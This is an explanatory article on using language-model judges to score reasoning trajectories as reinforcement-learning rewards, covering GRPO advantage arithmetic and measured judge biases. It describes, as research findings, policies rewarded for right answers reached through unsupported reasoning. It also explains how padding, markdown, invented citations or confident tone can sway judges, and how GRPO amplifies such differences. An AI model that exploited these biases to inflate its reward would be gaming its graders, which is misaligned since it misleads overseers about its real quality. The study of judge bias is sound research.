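# Language models as trajectory judges for reinforcement learning rewards: the bias and coarseness of a single overall score

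## What is a trajectory judge, and how does its score become a reward?

A trajectory judge is a language model that reads another model's whole attempt at a problem, including its reasoning and final answer, and assesses how good the attempt is. Researchers use these judges in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The judge's score can be all or part of that reward.

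The *policy* is the model being trained. A *trajectory* is everything the policy writes in one complete attempt, including the answer. For an agent, which takes actions such as running code or opening web pages, the trajectory is the record of those actions and their outcome. A *judge* is a language model prompted to assess a trajectory, and a *holistic score* is a single number the judge returns for overall quality.

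Researchers added judges to this kind of training to fix a weakness in a simpler reward. When a problem has a known answer, as most school math problems do, a short program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one and return 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is an *answer reward*, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper about adding step-by-step feedback to such training, notes that an answer reward is reliable, and hard to cheat as long as the checking program is sound, but does not show which steps of the reasoning helped.

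### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*AutoRubric-R1V* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of rewarding only the final answer with two trajectories from a model that reads images as well as text. Both answer a geometry question about a door and rhombuses. One wrongly halves the sides of the rhombuses, gets 11, and then switches to 20 without explanation. The other derives 20 step by step without a mistake. Because both end on the correct answer, they earn the same reward, and training makes both ways of working more likely.

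*ContextRL* (2026) gives a similar example from physics. The policy picks the correct option, B, in a question about magnets, but its reasoning has the first pair attracting each other, with a north pole facing a south pole. The picture shows two south poles facing each other. The policy was right by luck, and a reward based only on the answer would reinforce that reasoning.

The same problem occurs in text-only tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 40 such tasks with a reward for the answer, and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training. The first was whether the model used its reasoning, which they tested by cutting the text off at successive points and checking how much the predicted answer changed. The second was whether the reasoning was complete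 enough to follow. They deleted the answer from it and had a second model work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two results agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own. In their main runs, with a three-billion-parameter model, training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had increased by more than 50 points. The most likely explanation is that the model could do many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning, so rewarding the answer did little to shape what it wrote. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

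So the answer reward does not always spoil reasoning. It just fails to look after it.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

One kind of faulty trajectory, *reasoning-answer inconsistency*, is easy enough to detect that researchers have built a measure of it. In such a trajectory, the final answer differs from the conclusion the reasoning reaches. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the policy derives X = −11 but submits 10, which the checking program accepts.

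A model's final answer can be inconsistent with its reasoning, as a question in the appendix of Jia and colleagues (2025) illustrates. The policy must choose, from four options, the greatest possible height of a truck 3.2 metres wide in a tunnel whose cross-section is a semicircle of radius 3.4 metres. The correct answer is 3 metres. One model, whose training had encouraged it to recheck its work, calculated 0.4 metres, wrote that it would double-check the options, and then chose 3 metres without any further calculation. Another model, trained on the answer reward alone, calculated about 2.88 metres and chose the nearest option, 2.8. Both trajectories are inconsistent, but only the first was marked correct.

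*Strict accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct and also consistent with their own reasoning. The 2026 paper calls it reliability-conditioned accuracy and computes it by subtraction:

strict accuracy = accuracy − share of answers that are correct but inconsistent

Subtracting correct but inconsistent answers from accuracy can change whether a training run looks successful. Jia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model that reads images, on the answer reward and tested it before and after on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, while the share of answers that were correct but inconsistent rose from 1.7% to 6.2%. Strict accuracy therefore barely changed, going from 47.3% to 47.4%. By this measure, nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that the policy's own reasoning did not support. Among all trajectories,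 including those with wrong answers, the inconsistent share rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140.

In both papers, a language model judge measures strict accuracy. It reads the trajectory, extracts the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer, and decides whether the two match, with some allowance for rounding and missing units. It does not decide whether the reasoning is right. If a policy misreads the magnets, concludes B from the misreading and answers B, its trajectory is consistent, and strict accuracy would count it as a success.

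The consistency judge also makes mistakes, and Jia and colleagues (2026) found two recurring ones when they checked its verdicts by hand. In some multiple-choice problems, the content of the options appears only in the picture. A judge that reads only text sees an object described in the reasoning but only a letter in the answer, and reports a mismatch. In other cases, the policy states a provisional answer, briefly corrects it, and submits the correction, but the judge still treats the provisional answer as its conclusion. Both errors make a policy look less consistent than it is, so a training method that produces many late corrections could score somewhat lower on strict accuracy than it should. These errors are unlikely to explain a threefold rise, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of about a point.

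### A judge prompt from beginning to end

If a reward ignores the reasoning, one remedy is to have a model assess it. An older approach uses a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each reasoning step. Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that such models become unreliable when the problems or the policy's writing style shift away from their training examples. A prompted judge needs no special training. Researchers describe what they want assessed, and a general-purpose language model assesses it.

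The 2026 paper includes the prompt for one such judge. Its full wording matters because much of what follows depends on what such a prompt can obtain from a model. The judge is gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI. It does *pointwise scoring*, meaning it assesses each trajectory on its own, in a separate call. The policy makes eight attempts at every problem, so judging them takes eight calls per problem.

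The instruction begins by casting the judge as an expert evaluator of reasoning quality. It then sets out a scale from 0 to 1 with five anchors:

| Score | What the trajectory should look like |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | A clear and coherent derivation with sound mathematics |
| 0.8 | Mostly solid, with small slips that leave the core logic standing |
| 0.5 | Valid in part, with gaps or mistakes that make it less dependable |
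| 0.2 | Largely flawed, with major errors of logic or calculation |
| 0.0 | No reasoning, nonsense, or a plain failure to solve the task |

The instruction then tells the judge to consider whether the steps are coherent, whether the policy used the given conditions and visual facts correctly, how good the calculations are, whether the conclusion is clear and complete, and whether the policy handled uncertainty honestly instead of guessing. It assigns no weights to these criteria, so how much one bad multiplication lowers the score of a trajectory with elegant logic is left to the judge.

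The judge cannot see any picture included with the original problem, so it is told not to treat a claim as an error if the claim could plausibly have come from the picture and nothing in the text contradicts it. This rule is sensible, since otherwise the judge would mark down every true observation about the picture as unsupported. But it also prevents the judge from penalizing a policy that misreads the picture, for example by wrongly saying that the magnets attract, and then reasons correctly from there.

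The judge must reply in a fixed format with two fields, brief feedback on strengths and weaknesses followed by the score. Because a language model writes from left to right, putting the score last lets it depend on the feedback, rather than having the feedback justify a score already given. If some information is missing, the judge should still give its best estimate. The prompt ends with the problem and the policy's response. A program then extracts the score from the judge's reply and discards the feedback.

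This prompt does not include the correct answer. The lowest anchor covers trajectories that fail to solve the task, so the judge has to determine for itself whether the task was solved, even though it cannot see the problem's picture. The score can be any decimal between 0 and 1, but the instruction describes only five points and gives no way to distinguish 0.7 from 0.75.

Scores also mean different things under different prompts, so a 0.4 from one judge is not the same grade as a 0.4 from a different judge. Jia and colleagues (2025) give another holistic prompt, which they use to track the quality of a policy's reasoning at successive points in training, not to set its reward. Under this prompt, significant problems that undermine the solution earn 0.3 to 0.4, and generally sound reasoning with minor problems earns 0.7 to 0.8. The prompt also has an explicit rule for weighing errors of different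 severity, under which one severe error may justify a very low score, while several minor ones may leave a fairly high score.

### From the score to the update

The simplest way to use the score is to add it to the answer reward, and Jia and colleagues (2026) do so. For trajectory i,

R_i = v_i + λ · s_i

where v_i is the answer reward (0 or 1), s_i is the judge's score, and λ sets how much the judge counts. They take λ = 1, so the total runs from 0 to 2. With that setting the judge has as much range as the answer check. A wrong answer with immaculate reasoning earns 1, and so does a right answer with worthless reasoning.

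The total then goes into Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO has no fixed standard for a good reward. It compares each trajectory with the others that the policy produced for the same problem, which together form a *group*. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_N)) / std(R_1, …, R_N)

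Here N is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. To limit how much the policy changes, GRPO caps the benefit from raising or lowering a token's probability too far in one update, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model.

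For example, suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, two of them right, and the judge scores them as below. The standard deviation here divides by N, following the code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Trajectory | Answer reward | Judge's score | Total | Advantage from the answer alone | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.00 | +1.41 |
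| Right answer, bad reasoning | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.00 | +0.37 |
| Wrong answer, fair reasoning | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| Wrong answer, bad reasoning | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.26 |

The totals have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.67, so the top row's advantage is (1.9 − 0.95) / 0.67, or about 1.41. With the answer reward alone, GRPO would have given the two right answers the same advantage, but with the judge's score added, the well-reasoned one gets almost four times the advantage of the other. The badly reasoned right answer still has a positive advantage, so training still reinforces it, though less strongly.

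Now suppose that all four answers are right, and the judge's scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The answer reward is the same for all four, so on its own it would give advantages of zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. With the judge's scores added, the advantages are +1.10, +0.73, −0.37 and −1.46. In the mixed group, GRPO mildly encouraged a right answer with a score of 0.2, but here it strongly discourages one. The judge's scores alone now determine which trajectories the policy learns to imitate. The same happens when every answer is wrong, so GRPO reinforces whichever wrong answers the judge scored highest.

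Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the differences between scores. If those four scores were 0.81, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.74, the differences would be a tenth as large, but the advantages would be exactly the same. When the answer check doesn't distinguish between the trajectories, GRPO therefore amplifies small differences between the judge's scores, whether they reflect a difference in the reasoning or noise in the judge's scoring.

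An error in the judge's scores can affect the direction of training only if it differs between trajectories in the same group. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every trajectory for a geometry problem, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and no advantage changes. But a bias toward long answers can change the advantages, because some attempts at a problem are longer than others.

### The objection to a single score

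Jia, Zhang and Jiang ran this recipe in 2026 as one arm of a comparison. Six months earlier, in October 2025, they and three other co-authors had argued against it (Jia et al., 2025). They called asking a judge for one holistic score per trajectory the straightforward approach, but rejected it because such scores "are prone to bias and lack sufficient granularity". They added that it is unclear whether identical scores reflect comparable reasoning quality across different samples, which makes the reward less reliable. They proposed a *rubric* instead, a list of separate criteria for each problem that the judge checks one by one.

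They offer no measurements there to support the objection. They do report that a training run did worse when general criteria replaced the problem-specific rubric, but a final benchmark result does not show which of the alleged defects was responsible. Their appendix also relies on a holistic score from GPT-4o to show that the policy they trained with rubrics reasons better than one trained on the answer reward, which is a little awkward given their objection. This use is partly defensible because an average over a hundred trajectories can tolerate a good deal of random error in the individual scores, whereas GRPO acts on the scores from each group of eight. But averaging does not remove bias, which was their first complaint.

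The objection runs together several claims that could be true or false independently, and each calls for different evidence.

A judge is biased if something other than the quality of the reasoning systematically changes its score. Bias differs from *judge noise*, the random variation in a judge's score when it scores the same trajectory twice. Noise slows training, whereas bias that varies within a group teaches the policy to produce whatever the judge overrates.

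"Lack of granularity" could mean that the judge uses too few levels. For example, a scale may allow any decimal from 0 to 1 while the judge gives nearly everything 0.8. It could also mean that one number covers every step. A trajectory with nine good steps and one bad one then receives a single score, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to all ten. More decimal places would help only with the first problem. The answer reward is coarser than a holistic score because it has only two levels and also covers the whole trajectory with one number. Coarseness may therefore be a reason to look for something better than a holistic score, but not to go back to checking answers alone.

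The worry about equal scores depends on what "different samples" means, which could be different problems or different attempts at the same problem. GRPO never directly compares rewards across problems, so it may do little harm if a 0.8 means one thing in algebra and another in geometry. But if a judge gives 0.8 to two attempts at the same problem, one that halves the rhombus sides and one that derives the answer properly, their advantages are identical, and training treats them the same, as it did before the judge was added.

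## Which biases have been measured in language-model judges?

Bias is the best-studied of the faults that Jia and colleagues attributed to holistic scores, although most of the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. Studies usually test judges on ordinary chatbot answers using *pairwise comparison*, in which the judge reads two answers to one question and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues popularized this method in 2023. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that their early work found high agreement with human preferences, along with biases related to an answer's position, its length, and whether the judge had written it. Judges have changed considerably since then, and some of those findings no longer hold.

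### Bias, error and noise

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a definition of bias that researchers can test. A judge's verdict may depend on three things:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well each answer does the task. Z stands for features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task, such as length or tone. C is the context, including the order of the answers and any remark in the prompt about what other people think of them. A judge is biased if its verdicts change systematically when Z or C changes but Q does not.

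A judge can also be wrong without being biased, as when it prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. Some earlier benchmarks counted this as a bias, but Zhou and colleagues classify it as plain error because the judge missed a mistake and was not swayed by an irrelevant feature. A more capable judge should make fewer such errors, but it could still favor long answers.

To measure bias, they took pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one. For a bias toward citations, a language model rewrote the worse answer to include some and removed any from the better one. Another model then checked that the better answer was still better. They ran 18 judges on the original and altered pairs, covering 12 biases, and computed what they call the bias sensitivity rate:

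rate = right verdicts that became wrong / verdicts that were right at first

Judge noise inflates this rate, because an unstable judge will reverse some of its right verdicts even if the alteration has no effect on it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a roughly fortyfold spread in verdict stability across judges. It therefore helps to count reversals in both directions. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones. Its sensitivity rate was 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only about 2 points, from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Much of Claude's 10.2% was probably instability, while most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's reversals followed the planted features.

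A judge that tends to pick longer answers may be biased toward length, but the longer answers may well be better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measures verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which doesn't separate these two explanations. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparison data alone can never separate quality from a judge's preferences in presentation. Researchers also need trusted labels for some of the pairs, or control over how the answers are written.

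### Position bias

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depended on the order.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used an even simpler version, giving 50 pairs of identical answers to five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, so a judge with no preference would score 0. None scored above 0.04. The test is lenient because a judge can notice that the two texts are the same and declare a tie.

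Other recent studies find that position bias has declined, at least in strong models. In *Reliability without Validity*, the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Frontier models and models that reason before answering generally had less position bias than cheap ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges from 2024 and 2026 and finds that position bias has almost disappeared in the newer ones.

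Some recent judges still show position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of text summaries in which swapping the order changed which summary Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and leaned much less toward the second position.

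The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini usually favored the second summary in *BayesJudge* but favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). Although 29 questions is a small sample, the difference is a reason not to assume that a correction measured on one task will work on another.

Nobody has firmly established the cause. Soumik attributes the decline to better instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow directions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to preferences acquired in pretraining, but neither study tested its explanation.

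A judge can favor neither position on average and still change its verdict when the two answers are swapped. If it picks whichever answer comes first in half of these cases and whichever comes second in the other half, the two preferences cancel out in the average, but each of those verdicts is still unreliable. This explains how Soumik could find almost no position bias in Claude Sonnet 4 even though 32.8% of the model's verdicts on ordinary chatbot answers were ties when disagreements between the two orders were counted as ties.

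### Length and formatting

To separate length from quality, Soumik used two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In the other 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge biased toward length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that judges by content would choose it only in the second.

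Another set of pairs tested formatting by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share for the other.

| Judge | Padded over concise | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
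| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini judges clearly favored padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the concise version. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two, which is too little evidence to conclude that Claude is biased against length. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges usually chose it, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. The bias plausibly arises because longer answers usually do contain more, and some judges still reward length when it adds nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may also have been responding to a familiar style, but that would not explain Llama's score.

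Researchers disagree about whether the strongest judges still have verbosity bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found the bias strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of its 2026 language-model judges. The two papers used different tests and judges, which may explain the conflict. A judge's general capability does not seem to determine how strong the bias is. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, added length overturned 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts but 30.5% of o4-mini's, though both are strong models with nearly the same accuracy on the unaltered pairs.

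The formatting effect is larger, and it appears in four of Soumik's five judges. Preferring markdown would be reasonable if it were easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two annotators is a small sample.

Formatting matters much less when one of the answers is wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave incorrect math solutions a professional layout, with typeset equations and labeled steps, and left the correct solutions plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct solution in 97.6% of cases, and the weakest of their three judges did so in 91.2%. Judges seem to use formatting mainly to decide between answers they would otherwise rate about the same. This bias still matters when the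 judge's score is a reward, because GRPO magnifies small differences in groups where every answer is right.

### Citations, confidence, tone and popular opinion

Yin and colleagues built similar tests for authority and confidence, each with 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented research and institutions, while the right answer cited nothing. In the confidence test, the wrong answer used phrases such as "it is definitively established", while the right one hedged.

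Invented citations misled the judges far more than confident wording did. When the wrong answer had invented citations, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 78.8% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is about chance. When the wrong answer was worded confidently instead, they chose correctly in 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of cases, respectively.

Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges chose correctly before the rewriting, so some of the failures could be ordinary errors. But the two tests draw on the same source of questions, and Gemma's accuracy was more than 40 points lower on the authority test than on the other. Unless the questions selected for the authority test were much harder, the citations must account for most of the difference.

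Zhou and colleagues did include a baseline, and they found a smaller effect. Citations changed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts to incorrect ones, compared with 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 28.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their pairs came from general chatbot requests, not from questions chosen because people often get them wrong. A citation may influence a judge more when the false answer is already familiar, but neither group tested this.

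Researchers measure sentiment bias by changing the emotional tone of an answer. Zhou and colleagues made wrong answers cheerful and right answers neutral or regretful, which overturned between 3.0% and 8.3% of right verdicts for the four strongest prompted judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds that sentiment still affects judges from 2026, but that the particular prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in reversals. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. This could mean that a few emotional phrasings are unusually persuasive, or that a few rewrites made the answer worse, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts.

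Majority-opinion bias, or bandwagon bias, is a tendency to side with what most people supposedly think. The usual test adds a sentence to the prompt claiming, for example, that 90% of people prefer the second answer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, such a sentence overturned 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 8.8% of o4-mini's. None of the 2026 language-model judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* had the bias.

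### Self-preference

A judge that rates its own answers above those of other models may be biased toward them, or its answers may be better. Self-preference is hard to study mainly because these two explanations are hard to separate.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score that a judge gives to its own answers and subtracts a gold score, which is a trusted outside judgment of their quality. If the judge scores itself highly because its answers are good, the gold score will also be high and the difference will be small.

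*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates self-preference from errors on hard questions. If a model got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, so it may also fail to recognize the right answer when it acts as the judge. It will then choose its own wrong answer without any favoritism. To correct for this, one can compare how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and count only the excess as self-preference.

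Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs made up of its own answer and an equally good one from another model, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

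β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs in which both answers are from other models. One of the two is designated in advance as the target, and ρ₀ is the share of cases in which the judge chose the target in both orders.

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives β = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to prefer other models' answers, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, so β = −0.229.

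The control for equal quality is imprecise. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for calling a pair equal. Averaging their scores removes some of this noise, but many of the "equal" pairs may still differ in quality. However, Yang and colleagues had three experts group a set of deliberately difficult cases by quality, and the experts' groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

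A more serious weakness is that subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of those two entries counts as a success. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. Subtracting it does correct for a judge that changes its choice with the order. But LongCat's high score could still mean either that it favors itself or that its answers have a style most judges like.

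Separating self-preference from real differences in quality requires checking how other judges rate the same model's work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) does this with ten judges that scored selections made by themselves and by other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own selections and for others', but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that could barely tell good selections from bad, the study found no positive self-preference. An analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference either, although individual judges varied considerably.

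After these controls, self-preference no longer appears to be general across language models. Some judges may score their own outputs too high and others too low, and the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own outputs and for those of other models is a poor indicator of its bias.

Where favoritism exists, it may come from familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the judge can easily predict. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, but another model's writing can be too. This would help explain why researchers sometimes find that a judge favors related models as well as itself.

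### Which biases can affect a judge that sees one trajectory?

A pointwise judge scores one trajectory at a time, so neither the order of the candidates nor a statement that most people prefer one to another can affect its score. Zhou and colleagues did not test for either bias in the seven judges in their study that score one answer at a time. Order can still affect a pointwise judge that picks a score from a list of described options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that an option's position in the list affects how often the judge picks it.

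A pointwise judge can respond to length, formatting, citations, confidence and tone, because all of them are in the text of the trajectory. The seven single-answer judges assess each answer alone, yet both length and formatting biased them. When the worse answer gained the feature and the better one lost it, longer text overturned between 12.5% and 38.2% of their correct verdicts, and attractive formatting overturned between 20.4% and 50.2%. These judges are models trained to output a number, unlike the prompted judge in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

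A policy can also affect a pointwise judge by making claims about popular opinion, for instance by writing that most mathematicians accept a certain step. Putting such a claim in the judge's instructions tests something different.

Self-preference should matter less in GRPO than in a contest between models, because the same policy wrote every trajectory in a group, and a bonus shared by the whole group doesn't change any trajectory's advantage. But if self-preference is caused by familiarity, some trajectories may be more predictable to the judge than others, which would raise their advantages.

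The main evidence against verbosity bias in pointwise scoring comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They took 50 good answers, made 11 altered versions of each, and had six judges score every version separately from 1 to 10 under a detailed rubric. Added verbosity did not raise the scores. GPT-4o's average score fell slightly, from 9.12 for the original answers to 8.78 for the wordy ones, and most of the other judges also scored the wordy answers slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rubric's emphasis on correctness and relevance led the judges to treat needless length as a fault.

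The result is encouraging, but the design made a bias toward length hard to detect. Gao and colleagues had picked original answers that GPT-4o scored highly. These already averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the wordy versions could hardly score higher. The results also don't show that the rubric was responsible for the encouraging result. Gao and colleagues report that the relative penalty for altered answers was about the same with a minimal prompt that only asked for a score from 1 to 10, although the detailed prompt produced lower scores overall.

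The study found a much larger drop for wrong or irrelevant references, from 9.12 to 3.94. The lower score may be correct, since a false reference is a real defect in an otherwise good answer, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that invented citations mislead judges. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the study's procedure, which kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge had already given it at least 9.

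### How well do prompts, critique and training reduce bias?

Yin and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to warn the judge by describing the relevant bias in its prompt before it compares the answers. They also tried self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of a named bias, and then decides again. Each cell below gives the results for the standard prompt, the warning and self-critique, in that order. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except in the position row, which gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

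| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
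| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Warnings reduced citation bias the most, raising accuracy by 12 to 24 points, but had almost no effect on length or formatting bias. Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 cases, with the largest gain on length bias for Gemma, the weakest judge. It was less effective than a warning against citation bias. Of the 106 citation cases Claude had initially judged wrongly, self-critique fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. During its critique, the judge often identified a citation as fake but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

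Self-critique needs at least one more pass for each verdict, which adds up when a judge must score eight trajectories for every problem. It works better when the prompt names the bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias", its accuracy in the length test was 94.8%, barely higher than with the standard prompt.

An external critic, which other researchers had trained to detect four biases, was less dependable. It lowered accuracy in five of nine cases involving biases it had not seen in training. It also reduced Gemma's consistency across orders from 83.7% to 60.4%, even though it had been trained to detect position bias.

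Soumik tested more general changes to the prompt. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method consistently reduced the preference for padding across judges. Combining step-by-step reasoning with a rubric and a swap of the answer order raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%. But on harder pairs, where the worse answer was superficially appealing, the same combination reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Part of the problem was the swapping rule, which recorded a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagreed, even when one answer was clearly better.

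To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues replaced overall scores with five choices between two answers, one each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and let the majority decide. They report that this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models with strong bias. The method requires two answers, so a pointwise judge cannot use it without modification.

Researchers can also train a judge to resist bias. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on examples that varied order, length and formatting without changing the meaning. It also rewarded the model for reaching the same verdict whether it scored answers separately or compared them. The model's agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement between its separate scores and its comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still conflicted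 about a third of the time. These overall figures don't show how much any particular bias fell.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on data that included pairs in which the wrong answer had the misleading features. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those pairs reduced the rate only to 20.7%, so the added pairs accounted for much of the improvement. Accuracy on four general tests of judging was only about 1 to 4 points lower than after training without them.

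However, the judge seems to have learned to treat the planted features as signs of a wrong answer. Before training, it was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the altered ones, as one would expect of a biased judge. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. A judge that had learned to ignore these features should be about equally accurate on both.

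The authority, confidence and formatting tests by Yin and colleagues have the same limitation. The misleading feature is always attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that penalized every citation would score very well. To detect this overcorrection, researchers would also have to add citations, confident wording and neat formatting to correct answers and check that the judge still accepts them. A judge with a reversed bias would still reward a policy for changing its style instead of its reasoning.

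## How well do judges assess a whole reasoning trajectory?

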